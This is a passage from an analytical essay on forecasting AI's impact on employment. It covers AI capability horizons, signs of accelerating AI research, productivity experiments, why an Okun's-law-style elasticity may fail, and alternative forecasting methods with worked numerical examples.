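Here 0.301 is log₁₀ 2. When the slope is shallow, a small upward shift in the curve moves the 50 percent point far to the right, so the horizon doubles quickly even if success rates barely change. A doubling time of 2.7 months with a slope of −0.27 implies that log-odds rise by about 0.36 a year. METR's doubling time of four months, with a slope of −1.08, implies a rise of about 0.98. A task on which models now succeed half the time would reach 59 percent in a year at the first rate and 73 percent at the second. By this measure, AI has improved nearly three times as fast on METR's tasks, despite the longer doubling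 time.

Even on METR's tasks, AI success rates would take a while to rise. With a slope of −1.08, a model succeeds on about 25 percent of tasks ten times as long as its horizon. If horizons double every four months, the success rate on those tasks rises to 75 percent in a little over two years. That is still fast for a worker who has to retrain.

A sudden increase in the measured horizon may also come from using task length to measure ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data for 26 models without assuming a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of task length. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so a model that can do the 3-minute tasks needs little extra ability to do the 30-minute ones. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes much more. A steady rise in ability could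 therefore make the horizon jump as models move through the 2-to-30-minute range.

The latest horizon estimates are also too imprecise to reveal a jump. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says that in January 2026 she expected the longest horizon to grow from about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, to 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.5's successor, released two and a half months after it, scored about 12 hours. Doubling every four months would have given 7.7 hours, and doubling every seven months 6.4. But the 95 percent confidence interval for the successor's score ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the model could have been on either trend or far above both.

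The intervals are wide because few tasks are long enough to challenge the best models. METR (2026) enlarged its test from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, but only 31 take a person eight hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

The rate of growth is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) found that uncertainty about how long the tasks take people could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent. If every task length is overestimated by the same factor, every horizon rises by that factor and the growth rate stays the same.

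In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America, exponential growth continued on some tasks whose results a computer can check, but models did worse on work that required judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

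Results from inside AI companies also suggest that the benchmark overstates what AI can do in practice. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with the companies' own data on real research work. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated horizons did, which suggests that the benchmark overstates the growth rate as well as the level.

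### Is progress speeding up?

The best evidence for a change in the rate of progress comes from one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is based partly on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number.

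Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate. Including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4 times. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI's help with research. Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

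Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the scores of released models alone could also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no change in the rate of progress. A year of data on few models can't easily distinguish such a jump from a faster rate, as the table of index scores shows. Mowshowitz argues that scores for unreleased models settle the matter, because they keep rising at the faster pace after the jump. Those scores make a one-off jump less likely, but a single year is a short period from which to infer a lasting change.

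Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling the pace of AI progress would require researchers' work to speed up about 10 times. Capability depends on both computing power and better methods, so if computing power grows as before, methods must improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers' work must speed up by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times. Allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find raises the estimate to about 10. The assumptions are rough, but they show how a very large gain in one input can produce only a moderate gain in the result when other inputs don't keep up.

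Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported a different experience in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), released in October 2026. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the laboratory found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the laboratory attributed to more computing power and investment. A month later, however, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

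The two companies' findings are compatible because each company measured its own models against its own past, and one could have accelerated while the other did not. If only some developers have sped up, that would help explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes all developers. A single model above the trend, like Google's, could be either a jump in level or the start of a faster rate, and later models could show which.

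The survey by Mertens and colleagues can't settle this either, because its newest models date from August 2025, before the period in which METR finds the acceleration. If the yearly gain in log-odds on the survey's tasks had doubled since then, success on 90-minute tasks would reach about 98 percent by the start of 2030 instead of 92 percent. The failure rate would then be 2 percent instead of 8, which could determine whether someone has to check every answer.

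Past acceleration in AI capabilities does not guarantee further acceleration. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describes a slowdown, continued progress at current rates and a dramatic acceleration as all plausible before 2030.

### From better models to more work done

Large jumps in the computing power used to train language models have so far produced much smaller gains in their users' productivity. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) randomly assigned 300 professional translators to work alone or with one of 13 models of different sizes. Each tenfold increase in training computing power cut the time per task by 12.3 percent on average, with slower translators saving 21 percent and faster ones only 5 percent. Training computing power has differed by a factor of about 70 between successive numbered versions of GPT, which by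 the same estimate cuts the average time per task by 23 percent.

A second experiment used longer tasks and more occupations. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers tasks that took about 26 minutes on average. With each year of model progress, people finished 8 percent faster. The estimated effect of a tenfold increase in computing power alone was about 6 percent, half as large as for translators and too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Each year of model progress saved 10.7 percent of the time spent on writing and analysis. On tasks that also involved using other software, such as building a chart and emailing it, the saving was 4.8 percent and not statistically significant.

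The largest jump came from gaining access to any of the models at all, which raised basic earnings per minute by 81 percent because people finished more acceptable work in the same time. At 8 percent a year, model improvements would take about seven years to produce the same gain. An employer may therefore see a bigger jump in output when it first adopts AI than from any later upgrade.

On writing and analysis, people working alone scored an average of 3.5 out of 7 for quality. AI working alone scored half a point higher with each tenfold increase in computing power, and the best models scored above 6. But people who used AI scored about 4.35 whichever model they had, because they improved the weaker models' drafts and made the stronger models' drafts worse.

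This threshold could matter for jobs. As long as a person edits the AI's answer, a better model doesn't improve the quality of the final result. If the employer starts using the answer unedited, quality jumps from 4.35 to 6 and the editing work disappears, even though the model may have improved only slightly that year. The experiment can't show when employers would do this. Its tasks were short, and the models worked through a simple chat window without the tools that current AI agents have.

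Merali extends the 8 percent trend for a decade and uses Acemoglu's formula to estimate that AI will raise US productivity by about 20 percent. That is probably too high, because the formula's input should be the saving in labour cost, which can't exceed 100 percent, and Merali enters a productivity gain of 175 percent. A worker who produces 2.75 times as much per hour takes 64 percent less time to produce the same amount, and entering 64 percent gives a result of about 7 percent. Merali also assumes that firms will find it worthwhile to use AI on every exposed task.

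Neil Thompson, who worked on the survey with Mertens, expects AI adoption to take much longer than capability growth. On the Goldman Sachs podcast, he described two obstacles that better models don't remove. The AI needs information that may be hard to provide, such as private medical records, and the system has to cost less than the work it replaces. Large firms can spread that cost over more work, so he expects them to automate first. People in the 1980s also identified many routine tasks that computers could do, but firms have automated only a fraction of them.

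Slow adoption smooths out the effect of capability jumps on employment. Suppose a new model could do 20 percent of office work from the day of its release. If firms adopted it at an even pace over ten years, it would automate 2 percent of the work each year, and a statistician might never notice the jump in employment data. If they took two years, it would automate 10 percent a year.

The delay may shrink, however. Much of Thompson's list concerns the first installation of an AI system: connecting it to a firm's records, meeting legal requirements and reorganising the work. A firm that has done this can switch to a better model at far less expense. Later gains in capability could then reach the workplace sooner than the early ones did, and a forecaster who relied on the lag measured in the first years of AI would overestimate later lags.

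A smooth gain that crosses a threshold is the best-supported kind of discontinuity and the most likely to affect jobs abruptly. A lasting increase in the rate of progress is plausible, but the evidence for it comes mainly from one company and from tasks with clear answers. There is little sign so far of a sudden jump in capability across many kinds of work. Forecasters therefore have more reason to worry about a change in how employers use ordinary improvements than about one extraordinary model. Such a change would also mean that the elasticity is no longer the size estimated from earlier years.

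## Where does the comparison with Okun's law fail?

Okun's law and an AI-to-employment elasticity both summarise how jobs respond to another variable, but they differ in what drives the response, how measurable the input is, how much data there is and how much the future may differ from the past. Most of these differences make the AI elasticity less reliable than Okun's coefficient.

### Swings in demand and gains from automation

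Okun's law mostly reflects swings in demand, which move output and jobs in the same direction. Automation can raise output while cutting jobs, so data that mix the two can be misleading.

Suppose one percent more output lowers unemployment by 0.4 points when demand causes the growth, and raises it by 0.3 points, the Goldman Sachs figure, when technology does. If the two causes are unrelated, the slope fitted to the combined data is an average of −0.4 and +0.3, weighted by each cause's share of the variation in output growth. If technology accounts for 10 percent of the variation, the slope is −0.33. At 30 percent it is −0.19, and above 57 percent it is positive. An economist might conclude that unemployment had stopped responding to demand, even though its responses to demand and technology had not changed.

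Automation's own effect can also have either sign. Gan's formula for the elasticity of human work with respect to AI capability, −σ(1 − ψ), holds output fixed, and Gan notes that the sign is open once output can grow. If firms pass their savings on to customers, a standard extension gives:

elasticity of human work = (η − σ) × (1 − ψ)

Here η is the demand elasticity, σ is again how easily AI replaces people, and ψ is again the human share of the cost. With σ at 2 and ψ at 90 percent, the result is −0.1 if η is 1 and +0.1 if η is 3, even though AI replaces people equally easily in both cases. Bessen's textile mills show that η can fall as a market fills up, so the sign of the result can also change over time.

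*Displacement Is Endogenous* simulates the same dependence on demand in a labour market with 300 job seekers and 25 firms that each start with eight positions. People find openings slowly, while software agents can apply to five firms each period. Firms hire the cheapest adequate applicant, and they dismiss a person if replacing them with an AI system would save more than the dismissal costs.

If the number of positions is fixed, AI raises unemployment by 23.7 percentage points, because every position that AI fills is one fewer for people. If firms can add positions, the rise is 4.1 points when AI costs 70 percent of a person's wage and the demand elasticity is 2. The rise shrinks as demand becomes more elastic, and almost disappears when demand is very elastic.

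Cheaper AI also raises unemployment less in this market. When AI costs as much as a person, unemployment rises by 9.2 percentage points, more than twice as much as when AI is 30 percent cheaper. Firms expand to 312 positions when AI is cheap, compared with 277 when it is expensive, and people get some of the extra jobs. A forecaster who measured AI progress by its falling price would therefore find that progress lowered unemployment, even though unemployment is higher with AI than without it.

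The effect also depends on when it is measured. In the main version of the simulation, unemployment is 8.3 points higher in the period when AI arrives, 2.9 points higher midway through the rest of the run and 4.5 points higher at the end. The simulation fixes wages, so people can't compete by accepting lower pay, but it illustrates how one technology can produce very different elasticities.

Okun's coefficient has consistently had the same sign in long samples, so its record is little help in judging whether an estimated AI elasticity has the right sign. A forecaster who used that record to allow for an error of 25 or 50 percent in the elasticity would still be assuming that the sign was right.

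### Capability has no natural unit

A one percent rise in GDP means the same thing whether GDP is measured in dollars or cents. Statisticians revise GDP and disagree about how to adjust it for quality, but it still measures an amount of money. A capability score usually has no such unit, and its zero point and the spacing between its values depend on which tests the designers chose and how they combined them.

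Multiplying every score by ten would leave an elasticity unchanged, because the percentage changes would be the same, but other changes of scale do affect it. Suppose an AI score rose from 20 to 30 while employment in an occupation fell by 2 percent, and a forecaster expects the score to reach 60. The table shows the forecasts from the original score and from two other scales for the same AI systems.

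| Scale | Past change | Fitted elasticity | Expected change | Forecast fall in employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 20 to 30 | −0.05 | 30 to 60 | 3.4% |
| Original score plus 100 | 120 to 130 | −0.25 | 130 to 160 | 5.1% |
| Scale that doubles every 10 points | 4 to 8 | −0.03 | 8 to 64 | 5.9% |

All three scales rank the systems in the same order and fit the past data equally well, but their elasticities differ by a factor of more than eight, and the largest forecast is 1.7 times the smallest. More accurate employment data wouldn't settle which forecast is right, because the forecasts differ in how they extend the line beyond the past data.

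Measuring automation by a physical quantity such as computing power is less arbitrary. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them. Its automation index is the computation needed for the most demanding task that machines can do, and this index grows exponentially. But the share of tasks automated still depends on how many tasks need each amount of computation.

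In one business-as-usual scenario, the share of tasks left to people has a constant elasticity with respect to computing power. In the accompanying scenarios for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task people can, each tenfold increase in computing power automates the same percentage of all tasks until none are left. A constant elasticity therefore holds only in the first scenario, and a forecaster can't tell which scenario applies without knowing how hard the remaining tasks are.

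Surveys of expected AI capability require a similar choice about how much work their tasks represent. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 US adults when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks, ranging from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery. They assumed that the eight tasks together represented 95 percent of knowledge work. The median respondent expected AI to be able to do six of them by 2030, which corresponds to 44 percent of all tasks in the economy under that assumption. If the eight tasks represented 70 percent of knowledge work instead, the same answer would correspond to 33 percent of all tasks.

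The unit problem makes it hard to apply an elasticity estimated with one measure to another, especially when moving from robots to AI, because a count of robots and a benchmark score have no common unit. It doesn't bias forecasts in a particular direction. Goldman Sachs avoids the problem by using productivity, which has a comparable unit, but then has to forecast how much productivity AI will add.

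### One episode instead of many cycles

Economists can fit Okun's law to some of the twelve US recessions since 1948 and check it against the others, which is how they know that the coefficient drifts. Generative AI has been in wide use for about four years. In that time, its capabilities have only increased and the US has had no recession.

When a measure only rises, its effect is hard to separate from that of anything else with a trend. Suppose an occupation has been shrinking by 1 percent a year for reasons unrelated to AI, while an AI index has risen by 50 percent a year. The fitted elasticity of employment with respect to the index is −0.025, although AI has no effect. Forecasts based on it will be accurate as long as both trends continue, but will fail if AI accelerates, which is when people will most need them. If the index rises a hundredfold in three years, the elasticity predicts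 an 11 percent fall in employment, when the true fall would be about 3 percent.

Okun's law is less exposed to this mistake because output growth and unemployment have reversed direction together a dozen times, and an unrelated trend is unlikely to produce that pattern.

Comparing many occupations gives economists more observations, but all of them come from the same few years. An occupation exposed to AI may also have been more affected by the pandemic, higher interest rates or the spread of remote work. Gan cites research by Lambert and Schindler, who found that the jobs most exposed to AI are largely those that people can do from home. When they included both AI exposure and the ability to work from home in their hiring regressions, the estimated effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. In Gan's own data, employment was more negatively related to AI exposure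 in 2022–25 than in 2019–22, but the cause of that change can't be identified from two periods, one dominated by a pandemic.

Such errors can overstate or understate AI's harm to employment. A decline in jobs that had already begun makes AI look more harmful than it is, while a strong economy or a construction boom can hide real losses. Earlier technologies provide more cases, but the machines, industries and decade differ in each one, so they are a poor substitute for repeated observations of AI.

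The short record of small effects is also consistent both with AI staying a minor technology and with the beginning of something much larger. Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios all start from the same estimates for mid-2026, when AI could affect about 14 percent of the economy's tasks and people used it in about 10 percent of the instances of those tasks, or about 1.4 percent of all work. Up to that date, GDP differs between the scenarios by no more than a few tenths of a percent, a gap that ordinary data revisions could hide.

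### Outside the range of past data

Okun's coefficient changed over time while growth and unemployment stayed mostly within their usual ranges. AI could push the economy well outside those ranges, and the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues show how a ratio that fits small changes can stop fitting when the changes are large.

As in the earlier example from their model, the share of work done with AI is the share of tasks it can affect multiplied by how often people use it for them. Automation and new tasks then determine how much work people lose:

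net loss of work = share done with AI × share of that automated × (1 − new tasks per automated task)

Output rises because each use of AI lowers costs. Only cognitive occupations, which employ 62 percent of workers, are exposed to AI. Employers want fewer people in those occupations, while demand for builders, cleaners and care workers grows as the economy gets richer.

Two frictions then turn this shift into unemployment. Wages for cognitive work move only halfway to their new market level each year, so firms dismiss people they would have kept at lower pay. Those people also struggle to change fields. In normal times, searching for a job outside one's own group of occupations is only 17 percent as effective as searching within it. This falls to 8 and 4 percent in the more disruptive scenarios.

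The table gives the main assumptions and the results for the start of 2030. The net loss of work follows from the formula above.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of that work automated | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Net loss of work | 1% | 6.75% | 27% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
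| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Rise in unemployment, points | 0.1 | 0.8 | 8.1 |
| Rise per 1 percent of extra GDP | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The rises are relative to an unemployment rate of 3.8 percent without AI. The modest scenario's small rise would be a small fall if it were measured from the actual rate of 4.0 percent in November 2026.

In the modest scenario, unemployment rises by about 0.06 points for each extra percent of GDP. A forecaster who applied that ratio to the extreme scenario's GDP would predict a rise of 2 points, a quarter of the model's 8.1. The ratio is imprecise because the modest scenario's reported rise of 0.1 points is rounded and could be anything from 0.05 to 0.15, but even the top of that range gives a prediction of only about 3 points. The substantial scenario's ratio also gives about 3.

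Most of this change comes from what happens after people lose their work. Each extra percent of GDP goes with a net loss of 0.81 percent of work in the substantial scenario and 0.83 percent in the extreme one. But each percent of lost work adds 0.12 percentage points to unemployment in the substantial scenario and 0.30 in the extreme one. People leave cognitive jobs faster than other employers can take them on.

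Part of that difference comes from an assumption. Korinek and colleagues make changing fields twice as hard in the extreme scenario as in the substantial one, though they also assume that growing occupations advertise jobs faster. The scenarios therefore show the combined effect of AI spreading further and becoming more disruptive, rather than the effect of wider spread alone. It is reasonable to worry that AI will become more disruptive, but Korinek and colleagues assumed this when they built the model.

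Unemployment depends as much on how quickly wages adjust as on AI. If cognitive wages adjusted immediately in the extreme scenario, unemployment would be 3.1 percent, lower than without AI, but cognitive workers would earn 42 percent less than they otherwise would. If wages adjusted very slowly, unemployment would be 15.2 percent. The same AI could therefore produce a negative or a strongly positive elasticity for unemployment, and the negative one would leave out most of the harm to workers.

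All these figures are model outputs, not data, and Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to them. The model leaves out business cycles and the drop in spending when people lose their jobs, which could make unemployment higher. It also leaves out robots that could do manual work, which is where displaced people find jobs in the model.

Other criticisms suggest smaller losses. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a web version of the model, some economists who reviewed it doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all. Some considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, and others thought the modest scenario understated what the data already showed. The model also omits the extra demand from building data centres.

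The exact unemployment figures therefore deserve little weight. A ratio that is stable across small changes may not hold for large ones, because adjusting wages, hiring and retraining all take time, and a larger shock puts more strain on each.

### Thresholds and bottlenecks

The effect of automation can also reverse at a threshold, even if the underlying economy stays the same. In Korinek and Suh's model, using plentiful machines for more tasks raises output and makes the remaining human work more valuable. It also crowds people into fewer tasks, which lowers their pay. The first effect is stronger at low levels of automation and the second at high levels, so wages rise and then fall as automation increases.

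People stop being scarcer than machines once the automated share of tasks reaches:

threshold = (K/L) / (1 + K/L)

K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour, measured in units that do equal work. With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, the threshold is 10/11, or 91 percent. The next table uses Korinek and Suh's wage formula for that case, with tasks that are very poor substitutes for each other (an elasticity of substitution of 0.2). It shows wages relative to their level with no automation.

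| Share of tasks automated | Wage |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.4 |
| 80% | 6.6 |
| 85% | 6.0 |
| 90% | 1.6 |
| 91% | 1.0 |

In this model, wages nearly triple as automation rises from 50 to 80 percent, then fall by three quarters over the next ten points. A forecaster with data from the first stage would expect wages to keep rising. Everyone in the model has a job, so the whole loss is in pay. If wages were slow to fall, as they are in the 2026 scenarios, some of the loss would appear as unemployment instead.

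The table holds the amount of capital fixed, but in practice automation makes investment more profitable, and more capital raises the threshold. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and investment. In their version with an endless supply of harder tasks, wage growth depends on the percentage of the remaining tasks that machines take over each year. With their illustrative parameters, a rate of 1 percent a year gives wage growth of 2 percent, and each further point adds two more until the rate reaches 9 percent. Beyond that, each extra point subtracts two, and above 18 percent wages eventually collapse to what capital earns for the same work.

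The parameters are too rough for the 9 and 18 percent thresholds to serve as warnings about any real economy. But the pattern matters for anyone using historical data, because every observation from a slowly automating economy would show faster automation going with faster wage growth, with no sign of the turning point.

In a scenario where AI quickly automates many tasks but leaves a long tail of difficult ones, wages collapse within a few years and start to grow again around the ninth year, once investment has caught up. A forecast using an elasticity estimated from the first few years would put later wages far too low.

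Bottlenecks limit how much output can grow when some tasks remain difficult to automate. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call these tasks weak links, because production needs all of them and the scarcest holds back the rest. They calculate what would happen if machines could do some share s of the economy's work, measured by cost, in unlimited quantities:

output after / output before = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

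σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. Software accounts for about 2 percent of GDP, so unlimited software would raise output by 2 percent if σ is 0.5 and by about 1 percent if σ is 0.3. Cognitive work accounts for a third of GDP, so unlimited cognitive work would raise output by 50 percent if σ is 0.5 and by less than 20 percent if σ is 0.3.

Bottlenecks limit AI's effect on growth but could increase the number of jobs lost per point of growth. In Jones and Tonetti's example, the automated work is worth a third of GDP, which is half of what labour earns. Half of all paid work would therefore be automated while output rose by less than a fifth. That is more than 2.5 percent of work lost for each percent of output gained, compared with 0.83 percent in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues. The calculation leaves out what displaced workers would produce in other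 jobs, so the eventual gain in output should be larger. Still, an elasticity tied to output could badly understate displacement where bottlenecks are tight.

Bottlenecks also delay large changes. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Faster growth requires automating most of these weak links. Until then, growth may stay close to its historical pace, and forecasts based on the past may do well.

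Extrapolating from past automation doesn't give a single forecast, because the result depends on which historical data one uses. When Jones and Tonetti assume that machines improve at the average historical rate for private business, US growth rises only from 2 to 2.5 percent a year by 2075. When they assume that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. The paper is preliminary and its estimates may change, but small corrections won't close a gap this large.

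Another possible threshold concerns the way firms are organised. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, distinguish how well workers do their own tasks from how well they coordinate. Larger firms can divide work more finely, but colleagues spend more time keeping each other informed. In their example, the most productive size for a firm is:

best size = 1.75 / (1 − coordination) − 1

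Workers with a coordination score of 0.75 do best in firms of six. At 0.9 the best size is about 16, at 0.97 it is about 57, and at 1 there is no limit. A small improvement near the top of the scale therefore increases the best firm size far more than the same improvement lower down.

If AI systems work inside firms alongside people, employment changes gradually as they improve. If they coordinate well enough to run whole firms without people, those firms could undercut human ones, and employment could fall suddenly even without a jump in AI capabilities. Imas and colleagues stress that their model is not a forecast, and current AI systems are far from coordinating that well. In research they cite, teams of AI agents failed on 41 to 87 percent of tasks, depending on the system. Imas and colleagues suggest that poor coordination is one reason why AI has had little effect on total employment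 so far. If they are right, data from today's mixed firms provide little evidence about competition from firms made up mostly of AI.

### Slow adoption as a reply

The best reply to these concerns is that firms adopt technology slowly, so AI's effects on employment over the next few years may stay within the range seen in past automation, even if its capabilities go beyond those of earlier technologies. An elasticity estimated from past automation could then be good enough for a forecast over that period.

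The scenarios offer some support. Anthropic notes that unemployment stays within its historical range in all but the extreme one, and almost all of the difference between the three appears after 2027. Differences in adoption alone can explain much of the gap. In the extreme scenario, AI can affect half of all tasks and people use it in 60 percent of instances. If they used it in only 20 percent, the net loss of work would be 9 percent instead of 27. At the ratios of unemployment to lost work in the substantial and extreme scenarios, that smaller loss would raise unemployment by 1.1 to 2.7 points, to between about 5 and 6.5 percent. That would be unpleasant, but unemployment has been that high before.

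Slower change also gives the workforce time to adjust without mass retraining. In *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, Tabarrok (2026) notes that a retiring accountant doesn't need to become a nurse if a young person enters nursing instead of accounting. If careers last about 40 years, roughly 2.5 percent of workers retire each year. Retirement alone could therefore reduce cognitive employment by about 9 percent in three and a half years and 25 percent in ten. In the extreme scenario, cognitive employment falls 21.5 percent by 2030, which is far too fast for retirement to absorb, but the same fall over a decade might be manageable. Tabarrok accepts that retirement and new entrants make little difference by 2030. Adjusting this way also puts the burden on young people, who would find fewer openings in the fields they had trained for.

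Unemployment can stay within its historical range while other parts of the economy move outside theirs. In the substantial scenario, unemployment is only 4.6 percent, but GDP grows by 5.4 percent a year, faster than in any year of the 1990s technology boom. Labour's share of income falls by four percentage points in four years, almost as much as it did in the four decades after 1980. A forecaster watching only unemployment could think the old relationship was holding.

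Slow adoption is also not guaranteed. Past technologies took decades to spread, but people have taken up language models much faster, and even the extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues assumes slower adoption than language models have had. In *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, Brown (2026) reports that Korinek told Axios the next year or two should show how quickly capabilities, adoption and productivity are rising. Brown adds that other economic shocks could obscure the early signs.

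Slow adoption therefore supports using historical elasticities for a year or two, with more caution as AI spreads. A few accurate forecasts at low levels of use would not justify applying the same elasticity at high levels. In the model, the modest and extreme scenarios look almost identical in 2026, so a forecast for that year could be accurate under either.

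## What can a forecaster use instead of a fixed elasticity?

Forecasters can widen the range around a historical elasticity, let it change over time, or estimate each step from AI capability to jobs separately. They can also write several scenarios or collect the judgements of experts and crowds. The table compares these five methods. Its horizons are rough judgements, not test results.

| Method | What it needs | How it tends to fail | Horizon it suits |
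|---|---|---|---|
| Past elasticity with a wider range | Estimates from several past periods | The range omits changes that have no precedent | One to two years |
| Elasticity that varies over time | A long series of frequent data | It adjusts slowly after a sudden change | Up to about two years |
| A separate estimate for each step | Data on capability, adoption, productivity and re-employment | Errors in the steps multiply | Two to ten years |
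| Scenarios | A consistent model or story for each | They usually lack probabilities and may omit what happens | Three years or more |
| Expert and crowd forecasts | Informed people and questions with clear answers | Many people can make the same mistake | Any, but mostly untested beyond a few years |

### The case for a simple elasticity

Anyone can check a forecast that multiplies expected productivity growth by 0.3. If two forecasters disagree, they can see at once whether they differ over the productivity gain or the elasticity. Data could also contradict the Goldman Sachs rule, since it predicts how much unemployment will rise and that the rise will disappear after two years.

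A simple rule may also be more accurate over short periods. Lancaster and Tulip's version of Okun's law, with only a few coefficients, predicted Australian unemployment about as well as the central bank's staff. *Position* (Lee 2026), a review of ways to predict AI's effects on work, notes that linear time-series models do well while the economy's dynamics are stable and worse when its structure changes. Machine-learning methods can improve short-run forecasts, but they also become less reliable when economic relationships change.

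When data are scarce, a fixed elasticity can be the better choice because a richer model's estimate will be imprecise. Suppose AI adds 2 percentage points a year to productivity growth and the true elasticity is 0.4. A forecaster who uses 0.3 gets unemployment wrong by 0.2 points. A richer model might be right on average but estimate the elasticity with a typical error of 0.15, which makes its forecast wrong by about 0.3 points. In this example, the fixed figure is the better choice as long as it is within 0.15 of the true elasticity.

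### A three-year forecast worked three ways

The inputs in this example are illustrative. Unemployment would be 4.0 percent in three years without AI, and AI adds 2 points a year to productivity growth. The forecast is:

unemployment rate = 4.0 + elasticity × 2

Recessions, changes in immigration and other events unrelated to AI also cause errors. The example assumes that these errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, which is roughly what the Australian equation's unexplained changes of 0.25 points a quarter add up to over twelve quarters.

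With a single elasticity of 0.3, the forecast is 4.6 percent. Suppose instead that estimates from five past periods were 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, and the forecaster considers each equally likely. The central forecasts run from 4.2 to 5.2 percent.

The last version adds a 15 percent chance that the historical relation breaks. It gives a 10 percent chance to a case where displaced workers struggle to find new jobs, with an elasticity of 1.5 and expected unemployment of 7.0 percent. The other 5 percent goes to a case where lower prices raise demand for workers, with an elasticity of −0.3 and a central unemployment forecast of 3.4 percent.

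| | Single elasticity | Spread of elasticities | Spread plus possible break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | 4.6% | 4.6% | 4.7% |
| Mean forecast | 4.6% | 4.6% | 4.8% |
| 95th percentile | 6.1% | 6.2% | 7.1% |
| Chance of unemployment above 7% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 5.6% |

Adding the spread of past elasticities hardly increases the forecast's uncertainty, because ordinary errors are much larger. The spread has a standard deviation of 0.34 points of unemployment, which raises the total from 0.9 to about 0.96 (√(0.9² + 0.34²)). All five estimates come from periods before AI, so this small increase doesn't show that the elasticity is reliable.

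The possible break barely changes the median, but it makes unemployment above 7 percent eight times as likely. That difference would matter to a government deciding how much to set aside for unemployment benefits. The result depends heavily on the probability of the harmful break, which can't be estimated from historical data. If that probability were 20 percent instead of 10, the chance of unemployment above 7 percent would be about 11 percent.

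All three versions also treat the productivity gain as known, but published forecasts of the gain differ by a larger factor than these five elasticities do.

### Letting the elasticity change

A model with a varying elasticity revises its estimate as new data arrive, like the Kalman filter does for break-even growth. This works well when the elasticity drifts gradually, but after a sudden change the estimate takes years to catch up. If it closes a fifth of the remaining gap each year and the true elasticity jumps from 0.3 to 1.5, the estimate is only about 0.9 three years later (1.5 − 1.2 × 0.8³). A model that adjusted faster would also react more to random errors.

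For such forecasts, Lee recommends intervals from conformal prediction, which sets their width based on the size of the model's past errors. Newer versions allow for changing conditions, but any interval built from past errors can be too narrow just before a break. Adrian, Giannone and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy*, point out that the US Federal Reserve's intervals based on historical errors widen only after a shock has appeared in the data.

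A model with varying coefficients also has little data on AI's effect. Economists have quarterly figures for output and unemployment, but they can't directly observe how much productivity growth came from AI. For now, varying coefficients are more useful for estimating what unemployment would be without AI than for estimating AI's effect on it. That baseline depends on break-even growth.

### Estimating each step separately

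Lee proposes separate forecasts of AI capability, adoption, changes in how firms organise work, and employment. Forecasters can then find some mistakes early, because surveys can show within months that firms are adopting AI faster than expected, while the effect on employment may take years to appear. The Korinek and Jones model also separates these parts, so a forecaster can replace its adoption figure without changing the rest.

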